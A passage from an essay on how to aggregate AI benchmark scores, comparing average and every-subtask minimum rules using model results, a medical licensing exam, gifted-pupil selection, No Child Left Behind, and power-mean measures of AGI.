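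|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 60% | 83% | 85.8% |

The average is 25 points higher than full independence predicts. About 23 of those points come from repeated tries at the same prompt, because a model tends to get a prompt right every time or wrong nearly every time. If each prompt has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, the published figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 between two tries at one prompt. Among the best 12 models, the correlation between different prompts in a family was only 0.09 to 0.20.

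The tries at any one prompt may still be independent. The high correlation comes from mixing many prompts that a model almost always gets right with a few it almost always gets wrong.

This makes retries much less useful than they seem. Allowing four tries raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. If its failures were spread evenly over all prompts, at least one of four tries would almost always succeed. Weaker models gain more from retries because more of their failures are intermittent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer score came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

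Failing one prompt was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in its family. Among the best 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed exactly one prompt and solved the other three on all six tries. An evaluator looking for such failures would therefore learn more from new variants than from more tries at the old prompts.

Every model scored at least 98.5% when one right answer in 16 was enough, so that rule would have missed nearly all of the differences between models. When all 16 answers had to be right, scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on all 16. Refusals account for some of the wider gap. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its single-try score by at most 1.6 points but its 16-answer score by 4.4 points.

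These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models fail in everyday use, because the benchmark includes only prompts that at least one model from an earlier panel failed. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the prompts were finished, so the prompts weren't chosen for making those models fail. Individual people solved 90.8% of the original prompts, less than the best models did on a single try, and nobody has measured how often one person would meet the same rule by getting all 16 answers right.

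### Do the two rules rank models differently?

Kelly and colleagues also divide the 136 families into four categories, which allows a comparison of the average with the lowest category. The table shows nine of the 18 models. Each percentage is the share of families with all 16 answers right, and the column headings give the number of families.

| Model | Maths and algorithms (40) | Reasoning and language (18) | Spatial (27) | Vision (51) | All families (136) | Rank on all families | Rank on lowest category |
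|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98% | 84% | 73% | 70% | 81% | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 80% | 78% | 68% | 79% | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 89% | 72% | 67% | 77% | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 87% | 74% | 72% | 71% | 76% | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93% | 84% | 62% | 48% | 69% | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 78% | 57% | 56% | 68% | 11 | 10 |
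| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75% | 80% | 56% | 52% | 63% | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30% | 52% | 9% | 21% | 26% | 17 | 17 |

The other nine models have the same rank under both rules, and the rank correlation across all 18 is 0.98. GPT-6.1 Terra gains the most, moving from eighth to fifth because it is fairly even across the categories. Gemini 4 Hydrogen falls two places because of its weak vision score. Neither change is certain, because GPT-6.1 Terra's vision score is less than two points above Gemini 4 Carbon's and the 95% intervals extend more than ten points either way.

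Chance alone could explain GPT-6.2 Astra's lowest category score, 89% in reasoning, which represents about two failed families out of 18. If its true score were 92.4% in all four categories, and each family counted as either passed or failed, its lowest category score would average about 87%. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Hydrogen gives about 60%, well above its observed 48% in vision, so its weakness there is very probably real.

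Older results show similar agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues tested eight models in 2020 and grouped MMLU's subjects into humanities, social science, STEM and other. The models ranked in the same order by overall average as by lowest group score, even though several scored close to chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on 305 multiple-choice questions and also found that their ranking changed little from one area of law to another.

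The order does sometimes reverse. In the part of *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* that asks models to propose research ideas, six of the models have these results across the ten subjects:

| Model | Plain mean | Lowest subject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.6 | 47.5 (neuroscience) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.2 | 32.1 (neuroscience) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.3 | 28.9 (chemistry) |
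| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.9 | 31.6 (chemistry) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.2 | 24.5 (chemistry) |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 24.8 (chemistry) |

According to the paper, averaging the subject scores doesn't reproduce its overall score, but an average rule that weights subjects equally requires the plain mean. Claude Opus 4.1 is slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 on the mean but nearly three points behind on lowest subject score. DeepSeek-V3.2 is four points ahead of GPT-4o on the mean but 0.3 points behind on lowest subject score, a gap too small to take seriously.

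The clearest reversal is in GDPval, where Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher overall win rate than GPT-5 but a lower one on plain text, the weakest file type for both models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 14% of the plain-text comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%. Claude's win rates for PDF files, spreadsheets and slides were all between 45% and 48%. A company that needs every kind of document would have preferred GPT-5 under a rule based on the weakest file type, although neither model was good enough at plain text for the choice to matter much.

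Requiring repeated success can also favour a model with a lower average. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 66.6% of single tries, compared with 77.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. But Claude got all 16 answers right in 32.9% of families, compared with 31.7% for Gemini, because its wrong answers, though more numerous, were concentrated in slightly fewer families.

### Is the same subtask always the weakest?

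Models tested at about the same time tend to share a weakest subtask. Global Facts, Formal Logic and Virology were the three lowest-scoring of the 20 subjects for every size of Gemma. Virology was also the lowest-scoring of the four subjects for every model from *YourBench* discussed above. Vision was the lowest-scoring category for 16 of the 18 models on Humanity's First Exam. In Colombian law, models averaged 71% in procedural and administrative law, compared with 81% in labour law.

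Models can also share weaknesses on individual questions. In one family of spatial problems on Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three variants produced only 11 wrong answers in total. Errors this concentrated would normally suggest a faulty answer key, but Kelly and colleagues had checked this family by hand and found no fault in it, so models from different companies may share a real weakness here.

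The lowest scores are often too close together to identify the weakest subject reliably. When Gemma 27B reasoned before answering, Virology replaced Global Facts as its weakest subject, but the scores were 46% and 47%. With standard errors of about four or five points, their order could easily change on a new set of questions.

The weakest subtask also changes as models develop. Calculation was GPT-3's great weakness in 2020, but mathematics and algorithms was the strongest or joint strongest category for 14 of the 18 models on Humanity's First Exam. People showed the opposite pattern on the larger set of candidate prompts, with their highest accuracy on vision (84%) and their lowest on mathematics and algorithms (76%). A minimum based on what people find hard could be strictest where models are already strong.

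The lowest category can change even between settings of the same model. One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works before answering. At its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 96% in mathematics and 82% in vision. At low effort, it scored 57% in mathematics and 84% in vision. Its lowest category score therefore fell from 82% to 57%, while its single-try accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 93.1%. A developer who reports a minimum should state the effort setting, especially if customers will use a cheaper one.

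### How long does the minimum take to catch up?

The lag between the two rules depends on the gap between the average and the weakest subtask, and on how quickly the weakest subtask improves. On the MMLU leaderboard that Hendrycks and colleagues kept, this gap stayed nearly constant in the early years.

| Model | Average | STEM, the lowest group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned (original model from 2020) | 53.9% | 41.4% | 12.5 points |
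| Gopher (2021) | 60.0% | 47.4% | 12.6 points |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 67.5% | 54.9% | 12.6 points |

Among these models, the average score first passed 50% with the fine-tuned GPT-3, and the lowest group's score passed it with Chinchilla, at most about two years later. Chinchilla's average was 67.5%. Each group combines many subjects, so the lowest single subject must have taken at least as long to reach 50%, and probably longer.

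Progress was much faster in 2026. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro, available in preview from February, was right on 83.6% of single tries but got all 16 answers right in only 43.6% of families. The first models to get all 16 right in at least 80% of families came out after 26 July, at least five months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true gap between passing 80% under the two rules may be longer, because Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to the panel whose failures decided which prompts to keep. That selection lowered its score, and an earlier model might have passed 80% on single tries with a fairer set of prompts.

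The lag between the average and the weakest category was shorter. GPT-6 Astra got all 16 answers right in 83.4% of all families but 73.9% of the vision families. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had exceeded 80% in all four categories. All three models came out after late July, so the weakest category passed 80% less than four months after the average did.

Neither case is a reliable basis for predicting results under the old Metaculus criterion, because incorrect answer keys in Virology could keep that subject's score below 75% no matter how high the average rises.

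## What happened when people and schools were judged by such rules?

Examiners and governments applied minimum scores to people and schools long before anyone applied them to AI systems. In a British medical exam, one carefully derived minimum would increase failures by about a third. In American schools, a law that required every group of pupils to reach a target made diverse schools more likely to fail. States responded by adding exceptions, which changed the results as much as the pupils' scores did.

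### A licensing exam for doctors

PLAB2 is a practical exam for doctors who trained abroad and want to work in the UK's National Health Service. Candidates go through 18 stations, most with an actor playing a patient. At each station, one examiner awards up to four points for each of three skills: gathering information, managing the patient's care, and dealing with people. The examiner also gives an overall grade of fail, borderline, satisfactory or good. The organisers set the station's pass mark by fitting a line relating points to grades and finding the score on it that matches a borderline grade.

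*Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* (Homer, 2023) covers 442 sittings of the PLAB2 exam between November 2016 and March 2020, with more than 18,000 candidates. To pass, a candidate had to meet both an average rule, with a total at least one standard error above the sum of the station pass marks, and a count rule, with at least 11 of the 18 stations passed.

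Homer, a paid adviser to the exam, first checked whether the number of stations passed was worth using. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between candidates, was 0.76 for the total score and 0.73 for the number of stations passed.

We can reproduce both figures from the sources of variation Homer reports. Differences between candidates account for 11.6% of the variance in station scores, and 66.6% is unexplained. Averaging over 18 stations divides the unexplained part by 18, so the reliability of the total is

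11.6/(11.6 + 66.6/18) = 0.76.

The same calculation for pass-or-fail results gives 0.73. By this measure, recording only whether a candidate passed each station loses about as much information as dropping two or three of the 18 stations.

For a single station, the formula gives a reliability of only about 0.15. If candidates had to pass every station, their results would therefore depend heavily on luck. A good candidate with a 90% chance of passing each station, independently of the others, would have a 15% chance of passing all 18 and an almost 100% chance of passing at least 11.

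These figures leave out differences between examiners and between stations, because candidates in the same sitting generally face the same ones. Differences in examiners' strictness account for 16% of the variance in station scores, more than differences between candidates do. If we count both examiners and stations as sources of error, the reliability of either measure falls to about 0.7.

### Deriving the minimum from a borderline candidate

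A panel of mostly senior clinicians had set the minimum at 11 stations in advance, so it stayed the same even when a sitting was unusually hard. Homer compared four ways of calculating the minimum from the results instead.

The simplest way to set the minimum number of stations a candidate must pass is to require the same percentage of stations as the overall pass mark requires of points, but there is no obvious reason why the two should match. Another method uses the typical number of stations passed by candidates close to the pass mark. It failed in two sittings that had no candidates within one standard error of the mark, and in 12 sittings when Homer halved that distance. A third method estimates a borderline candidate's chance of passing each station and adds up the chances, but it ran into problems at about 9% of stations.

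Homer preferred to set the minimum number of stations a candidate must pass by fitting a line that predicts stations passed from total score. The minimum is the line's value at the overall pass mark, rounded to a whole number. In one sitting with 35 candidates, that value was 9.7, so the minimum was 10. Nine candidates failed on total score, and two more failed only because they passed too few stations.

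Homer's minimum ranged from 10 to 13 among the 372 sittings with all 18 stations. It was 11 in 68% of them, the same as the panel's fixed rule. If both Homer's minimum and the total-score rule were applied across all the data, 3,838 candidates would fail, about a quarter of them (978) on the minimum alone.

Many of the 978 probably scored close to the overall pass mark. The line runs through the middle of the results, so about half the candidates exactly at the pass mark should fall below the line, apart from rounding. For candidates close to the pass mark, the station minimum works much like a slightly higher pass mark. Homer's exam data can't show whether those candidates would have been worse doctors than the ones who passed, and Homer calls for more research on how accurately the two requirements work together.

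### Is a station minimum worth having?

Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* (OSCEs are exams made up of stations, like PLAB2), discuss why so many medical exams have such minimums. The usual argument is that without a minimum, a candidate could pass by doing brilliantly at a few stations and failing most of the rest, which could put patients at risk. They cite a 1996 study by Clauser and colleagues, in which expert judges strongly opposed letting good performances fully make up for bad ones.

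Homer and Russell suggest that minimums also reassure exam designers who don't fully trust their own tests. Designers usually plan which skills each station will cover before anyone writes the stations, and seldom check the finished exam against the plan. Checklists can also reward a candidate who performs the right actions without convincing the examiner. Requiring candidates to pass a minimum number of stations seems to protect against these flaws.

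This seems a weak reason for a minimum. If the stations test the wrong skills, counting how many a candidate passes doesn't fix the problem. Homer and Russell leave open how far the reassurance is justified, saying it depends on the quality of the exam.

They also give reasons against minimums. Turning a score into a pass or fail throws away information, and requiring candidates to pass a fixed number of stations ignores the exam's difficulty. Raising the minimum to allow for chance error would fail more candidates who are competent. The case for a minimum is weaker when all stations test closely related skills, because candidates with good totals will usually pass most stations.

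A count rule doesn't guarantee breadth either. Under the 11-station rule, a candidate could fail every station on one subject and still pass, as long as there were no more than seven of them. When Homer and Russell wrote, the US clinical skills exam instead required candidates to pass each of three separately scored areas. An examiner can measure a few broad areas, each scored across many stations, much more reliably than individual stations.

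### Choosing gifted pupils

American schools often choose pupils for gifted programmes using several measures, such as an ability test, an achievement test and a teacher's rating. They may require a high score on every measure ("and"), a high score on at least one ("or"), or a high average ("mean"). McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014), in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, compared the three rules by how many pupils they select, how varied those pupils are, and how accurate the decisions are.

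The "or" rule selected far more pupils than the "and" rule, and the pupils it selected varied more in academic readiness, according to the summary in *The Limits of Multiple Measures to Increase Equity in Gifted Programs* (Long, Peters and colleagues, 2024). McBee and colleagues also simulated the complicated scheme that the state of Georgia requires. In an earlier conference version, McBee, Pan and Peters had concluded that a scheme based on Georgia's law "may perform poorly" and that better alternatives existed.

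A simple model shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose that three equally reliable tests measure the same normally distributed ability, and that the truly gifted pupils are the top 10% in that ability. The "and" rule selects pupils who score in the top 10% on all three tests, the "or" rule selects those who do so on at least one, and the "mean" rule selects the 10% with the highest averages.

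| Reliability of each test | Rule | Pupils selected | Gifted pupils found | Selected pupils who are gifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | One test only | 10% | 68% | 68% |
| 0.8 | "And" | 4% | 39% | 96% |
| 0.8 | "Mean" | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.8 | "Or" | 17% | 93% | 54% |
| 0.6 | One test only | 10% | 54% | 54% |
| 0.6 | "And" | 2% | 20% | 93% |
| 0.6 | "Mean" | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.6 | "Or" | 20% | 86% | 42% |

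Nearly every pupil the "and" rule selects is gifted, but the rule misses most gifted pupils, and four out of five when the tests are less reliable. With two added tests, the "mean" rule is more accurate than a single test, but the "and" rule identifies far fewer gifted pupils than a single test would.

Much of this difference comes from the high thresholds. If the tests have a reliability of 0.8 and the school requires a top-20% score on each instead of a top-10% score, the "and" rule selects about 10% of pupils and finds 76% of the gifted ones, only four percentage points fewer than the "mean" rule. A school that wants an "and" rule should lower the thresholds as it adds tests.

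In this model, the correlation between tests equals their reliability, because only chance makes a pupil's scores differ. At a correlation of 0.6, the "and" rule selects 3.9% of pupils when there are two tests and 1.4% when there are four, while the "or" rule selects 16% and 24%. With three tests and a correlation of 0.3, the "and" rule selects 0.7% and the "or" rule selects 24%. Perfectly reliable tests can also have low correlations if they measure different abilities. The "and" rule would then select few pupils because few are excellent at everything, which isn't an error if the programme requires pupils to be.

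Real measures often agree less than one might expect. Fewer than a third of pupils in the top 10% on an ability test were also in the top 10% on teacher ratings, according to *Improving Identification Practices in Gifted Education*, a summary from NCRGE, a US research centre on gifted education. An "and" rule that required pupils to be in the top 10% on both measures would turn away more than two-thirds of the highest scorers on the ability test.

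Long and colleagues applied 64 selection systems to data on about 41,000 pupils in seven school districts. The systems combined 16 rules with two thresholds (the top 5% or 10%) and two comparison groups (the pupil's school or district). None of them selected pupils from different racial or income groups in proportion to their numbers, because average scores differed between the groups on all the measures. Comparing pupils within their own school made selection more proportional in districts where schools had very different populations, but the groups were still selected at unequal rates.

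### Every group in every school

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, judged schools by an every-subtask rule. Each state set a minimum share of pupils who had to be proficient in mathematics and English, and this share had to rise to 100% by 2014. The whole school had to reach it in each subject, and so did every large enough group of pupils, including racial groups, pupils from poor families, pupils with disabilities and those still learning English. At least 95% of the whole school and of each group also had to take each test. A school with five such groups therefore had 12 proficiency targets and 12 participation targets, and it failed if it missed any of them.

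Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger had already found that chance has a large effect on school results. In Education Next's *Randomly Accountable*, they and Jeffrey Geppert noted that the average American elementary school had only 68 pupils per grade, so a few unusually able or struggling children could noticeably change its results. One-off events, such as a flu outbreak or a dog barking outside during the test, added more variation. In North Carolina, such temporary factors accounted for nearly three-quarters of the variance in year-to-year score changes even among the largest schools.

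An early version of the law would have required schools to improve every year. North Carolina and Texas were improving rapidly in the late 1990s, but fewer than 2% of their schools raised their proficiency rates in both reading and mathematics every year for five years. Kane and colleagues estimated that at least 98% of elementary schools in the two states would have failed this requirement at least once. Congress changed the rule, and the final law judged schools mainly by their current proficiency rate.

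California's bonus scheme shows how chance affects a rule that every group must pass. A school received extra money if its scores improved enough overall, in every large enough racial group, and among disadvantaged pupils if there were enough of them. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems*, compared this to flipping a coin for each group and rewarding only schools that got heads every time. The table shows the share of elementary schools that won awards. The last column shows what the product rule predicts for the smallest schools if each group has the same chance as a school with only one group.

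| Groups that counted | All schools | Largest fifth | Smallest fifth | Smallest fifth, product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 88% | 82% | – |
| 2 | 78% | 78% | 73% | 68% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 59% | 56% |
| 4 or more | 65% | 69% | 47% | 46% for four |

The small schools with four or more groups won far fewer awards than those with one, although their average improvement was slightly larger (36 points compared with 33). The product rule predicts the small schools' results surprisingly well, considering that the groups overlap and differ in size. In the largest schools, it predicts that 59% of those with four groups would win awards, but 69% did. Chance matters less in large schools, so real differences in quality that help or hurt all groups at once probably matter more.

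Kane and Staiger also found that, in schools with white, Black and Latino groups, the three groups met their targets in 83%, 87% and 90% of schools. If the groups' results were independent, all three would have met their targets in 65% of these schools, and the actual figure was 69%. In 11% of the schools, white pupils were the only racial group to miss the target, so schools did not fail the rule only because they neglected minorities.

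Under No Child Left Behind, real differences between groups mattered as well as luck. In most states, the initial target was the proficiency rate of the school at the 20th percentile. Using average scores from North Carolina, Kane and Staiger estimated that 88% of Black pupils attended schools where the average for Black pupils was below that of the 20th-percentile school. Most of those groups would still have missed the target if more pupils had been tested.

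### What states did about it

Kane and Staiger warned that 50% to 80% of schools in many states could fail under No Child Left Behind. Davidson, Reback and colleagues (2013), in *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind*, found that 32% failed in the first year, ranging from 1% in Iowa to 82% in Florida. Within a state, schools were more likely to fail if they had more pupil groups that counted towards the result. But across states, the average number of these groups explained less than 7% of the variation in failure rates. Most of the differences between states came from how they applied the law rather than from how well pupils did.

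One common remedy was to ignore small groups. Most states set a minimum size of 30 to 40 pupils, but it could be as low as five or as high as 100. A minimum size removes the least reliable results, but it also means nobody has to answer for the pupils in smaller groups, and a school's target suddenly becomes harder to meet when a group reaches the minimum. In Texas before the new law, a group usually counted once it made up 10% of a school's pupils. Kane and Staiger found that 42% of schools with 9% Latino pupils received the state's top rating, compared with less than 20% of those with 10%. They also found signs that an unusually large number of schools had a share of Black pupils just below the threshold.

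Larger schools were also more likely to have groups large enough to count. THE Journal's *How State Accountability Systems May Overlook Low Performers* (2020) describes a later study of pupils with disabilities. The study found that middle schools were much more likely than other schools to have enough of these pupils to be held responsible for them, though the pupils did not do substantially and consistently worse in middle school than in lower or higher grades.

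States could also allow for chance with a confidence interval, which lowered the target more for smaller groups. Alaska's target for English was 64%, but under its 99% interval, a group of 20 pupils needed only 39%:

0.64 − 2.33 × √(0.64 × 0.36/20) = 0.39.

Eight proficient pupils were therefore enough for the group to pass. If each pupil in such a group independently had a 45% chance of being proficient, far below the target, the group would still pass about 75% of the time. The rule failed only scores significantly below the minimum, and any such rule is easiest to pass with the least data.

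The choice of interval could greatly change how many of a state's schools failed. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the share of Michigan's schools missing at least one proficiency target would have fallen from 19% to 5% if the state had applied its 99% interval to every school instead of only to very small ones. In the four states that used no interval, an average of 57% of schools failed in the first year. But states with 99% intervals had slightly higher failure rates than states with 95% intervals, because other choices, such as the minimum group size, also differed.

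Another exception, called "safe harbor", let a group that missed the target pass if its share of non-proficient pupils had fallen by a tenth since the previous year. Louisiana added a 99% confidence interval to this exception too. At one school in New Orleans, the share of fourth-graders proficient in English fell from 20% to 16%. The ordinary target was 37% and safe harbor required 28%, but the interval lowered the safe harbor requirement to 7%, so the group passed despite the decline.

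A single group often decided whether a school passed. In 40% of the schools where pupils with disabilities counted as a group, they were the only group to miss a proficiency target. Texas approved appeals from 1,718 schools that had failed because of federal limits on alternative tests for these pupils, even though the federal government had already refused to allow this. The approvals spared 22% of the state's schools a failing rating.

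Combining several years of results would have dealt with chance more directly. Kane and colleagues recommended this, weighting recent years more heavily for large schools and weighting years more evenly for small ones. Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light*, written after a new law had replaced No Child Left Behind, also argued for combining years and grades, so that the system could cover most pupils without relying on tiny samples. The disadvantage is that it takes longer to notice when a school suddenly gets worse.

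### Did the rule help the pupils it was meant for?

Kane and Staiger compared minority pupils in schools where their group was just large enough to count with minority pupils in schools where it was just too small. They found no improvement in scores at the threshold in either Texas or California. The comparison could have missed an effect. Schools near the threshold often could not be sure whether a group would count, so even schools below it may have tried to help those pupils.

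Later studies disagree about whether pupils did better after their school failed. Sims (2013), in *Can failure succeed*, studied California schools that were more likely to fail because a group of pupils was barely large enough to count under the state's rules. Davidson and colleagues report that pupils in these schools did worse afterwards. But most of the studies they review found that test results improved after a school received a bad rating, at least in the short run. The Shanker Institute's *Subgroup-Specific Accountability, Teacher Job Assignments, And Teacher Attrition* calls the evidence mixed on whether the law narrowed gaps between groups.

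Chance also produced some apparent improvements. North Carolina sent teams of educators to 15 of its weakest schools in 1997, and all of them improved enough the next year to lose the label "low performing". Kane and colleagues found that schools assigned such teams had scored 0.67 standard deviations below average the year before the state chose them, 0.79 below in the year it chose them, and 0.52 below the year after. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations measured from the bad year, but only 0.15 measured from the year before it. Part of the rebound came from picking out schools when their scores were unusually low, which is also why a model's worst subject score tends to rise on a retest.

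### From people to AI systems

Adding subtasks to a benchmark has the same effect as adding groups of pupils, because the product rule applies to both. The California results suggest that the rule can be a good approximation even when results are not perfectly independent. But the errors of one AI system could be more strongly correlated than those of different groups of children, since a faulty prompt can lower all its scores at once.

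PLAB2's reliability figures don't apply to a single AI system, because they depend on how much the candidates differ. If all 18,000 had been almost equally good, the reliability would have been close to zero, even with the same exam and chance errors. An evaluator deciding whether one system meets a minimum needs the standard error of its score instead. The 96% accuracy of the "and" rule in the gifted-pupil model also depends on the group tested, since it assumes that 10% of pupils are gifted. There is no comparable percentage for a single AI system, but the evaluator can still calculate the chance of a false pass or false fail for any assumed true scores.

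Homer's preferred minimum also needs a group of candidates, because the line relates their total scores to the number of stations they passed. An evaluator could fit such a line to the results of several AI models, but few may score near the pass mark, and models from one developer often resemble each other. The minimum would then depend on which models were available. The evaluator would probably do better to decide directly what a barely acceptable system should be able to do.

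An AI system could attempt thousands of tasks, far more than a person can. If PLAB2 had 180 different stations instead of 18, with the same sources of variation, the reliability of its total score would rise from 0.76 to 0.97, but no doctor could sit an exam that long. Evaluators can usually write more questions for an AI system, so they have less need for the generous allowances that states gave small groups of pupils. They would still have to check the grading, because more questions don't correct grading errors.

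AI developers can also respond to a minimum more easily than schools can. Kane and Staiger suggested that teachers may find it hard to focus on one racial group within a class, whereas a developer whose model fails chemistry can train it on chemistry. The lack of improvement in Texas and California is therefore weak evidence that a minimum wouldn't make developers work on weak subjects, although they might improve the test score more than the underlying ability.

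## When should a weak subtask count against a strong average?

A weak subtask should count against a strong average if the work requires that ability and the system has no way around the gap. Even an evaluator who knew a system's true score on every subtask would still have to decide whether excellent mathematics makes up for a missing memory. Researchers who try to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, disagree about how to apply this principle. Two of their proposals use the same scores, so any difference between the results comes from the rule each applies to them.

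### Ten abilities and their average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts tests designed for people to measure ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. The table shows the scores of two OpenAI models.

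| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 50% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **58%** |

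GPT-5's working memory score should probably be 40%, because its parts add up to four points out of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 a total of 57% on the definition's official page. The calculations below keep the original 58%, which the main critic of the average also used.

That critic is Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Fourati objects that an average lets strength in one ability offset the complete absence of another, and argues that a general intelligence needs adequate competence in all of them. The proposed alternative is the power mean. For k scores and an exponent p, it is

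Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₖᵖ)/k)^(1/p).

With p = 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, (s₁ × … × sₖ)^(1/k), and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls further, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest matters. A system that scores 40% in every ability has a mean of 40% whatever the exponent, so a drop in the mean as p falls means the scores are uneven. Fourati gets a single figure by averaging Mₚ over all exponents from −1 to 1.

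| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Combined measure | 7% | 24% |

### How much depends on one zero

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information after a session ends. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% instead of zero. Without the storage score, it would be 59%.

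The table shows GPT-5's results as that constant changes. The last row instead shows a change in ability, using Fourati's hypothetical successor to GPT-5, which scores 30% in memory storage and the same as GPT-5 elsewhere.

| Score in place of the zero | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001% | 58% | 10% | 23% |
| 0.0001% (Fourati's choice) | 58% | 16% | 24% |
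| 0.1% | 58% | 31% | 29% |
| 1% | 58% | 39% | 36% |
| 30% | 61% | 55% | 55% |

Raising the constant from 0.0001% to 0.1% doubles the geometric mean, though no practical test could tell those two scores apart. A system with a true score of 0.1% would answer every question wrong on a 1,000-question test 37% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues also award points in whole numbers, so a zero for memory could mean no memory or very little. The result also depends on the scale. Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and applying the constant on that scale gives the 10% in the first row, while the published 16% requires scores from 0 to 1.

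The combined measure is steadier, at 23% to 29% for the three smallest constants, but mostly because the harsher means are all close to zero. About 97% of GPT-5's combined score comes from exponents above zero. The other half of the range adds almost nothing to the score but doubles the denominator. Averaging over exponents from 0 to 1 would give 46%, and from −2 to 1 would give 16%. Fourati chose −1 to 1 as a moderate range, which is reasonable, but nothing about intelligence makes it the only right choice.

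The last row also shows that one missing ability, memory storage, accounts for nearly all of the gap between GPT-5's 58% average and its 24% combined score, while general unevenness accounts for little. With 30% in memory storage, the successor would still range from 30% to 100% across its abilities, but its combined score would be only six points below its average.

A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would average 90%, but its combined score would be 38%, slightly below that of a system scoring 40% in everything. I find it hard to believe that the uniformly mediocre system is closer to general intelligence, although Fourati could reply that it at least has some of every ability.

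### Do other benchmarks support the lower score?

Fourati argues that the combined measure matches results on two difficult benchmarks better than the average does. On one of them, a set of 23 reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Fourati reports that GPT-4 scored about 6%, which is much closer to its combined score of 7% than to its average of 27%.

GPT-4's 27% can't be compared with the 6% in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), because the 6% is a harmonic mean and belongs to GPT-4o, a later model. GPT-4o's plain average over the 23 tasks is 22.8%, fairly close to GPT-4's 27%. The benchmark can therefore support either rule, depending on which one is applied. The 6% also depends on a constant, because GPT-4o scored zero on two tasks and Kazemi and colleagues add one percentage point to every score before taking the harmonic mean. Adding a tenth of a point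 instead would have given about 1%.

The other benchmark is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%. Those scores are closer to 24% than to 58%, but the percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard its designers made it. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, at the same effort setting. Neither percentage measures how close the model is to AGI. A different choice of benchmark could have matched 58%. GPT-5.1, a slightly newer model, scored 61.6% on a test of long documents that Fourati cites elsewhere in the same paper.

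### When the weakest part decides the result

A better way to choose a rule is to ask how the subtasks combine in real work. In the first section, System A had true scores of 98% in law, 95% in history and 74% in chemistry, while System B had 84%, 80% and 82%. The table treats each score as the chance of doing one part of a job correctly, independently of the other parts.

| What the work is like | Quantity that matters | System A | System B |
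|---|---|---|---|
| Each job is in one subject, chosen at random | Arithmetic mean | 89% | 82% |
| Each job needs all three subjects, with one attempt at each | Product of the scores | 69% | 55% |
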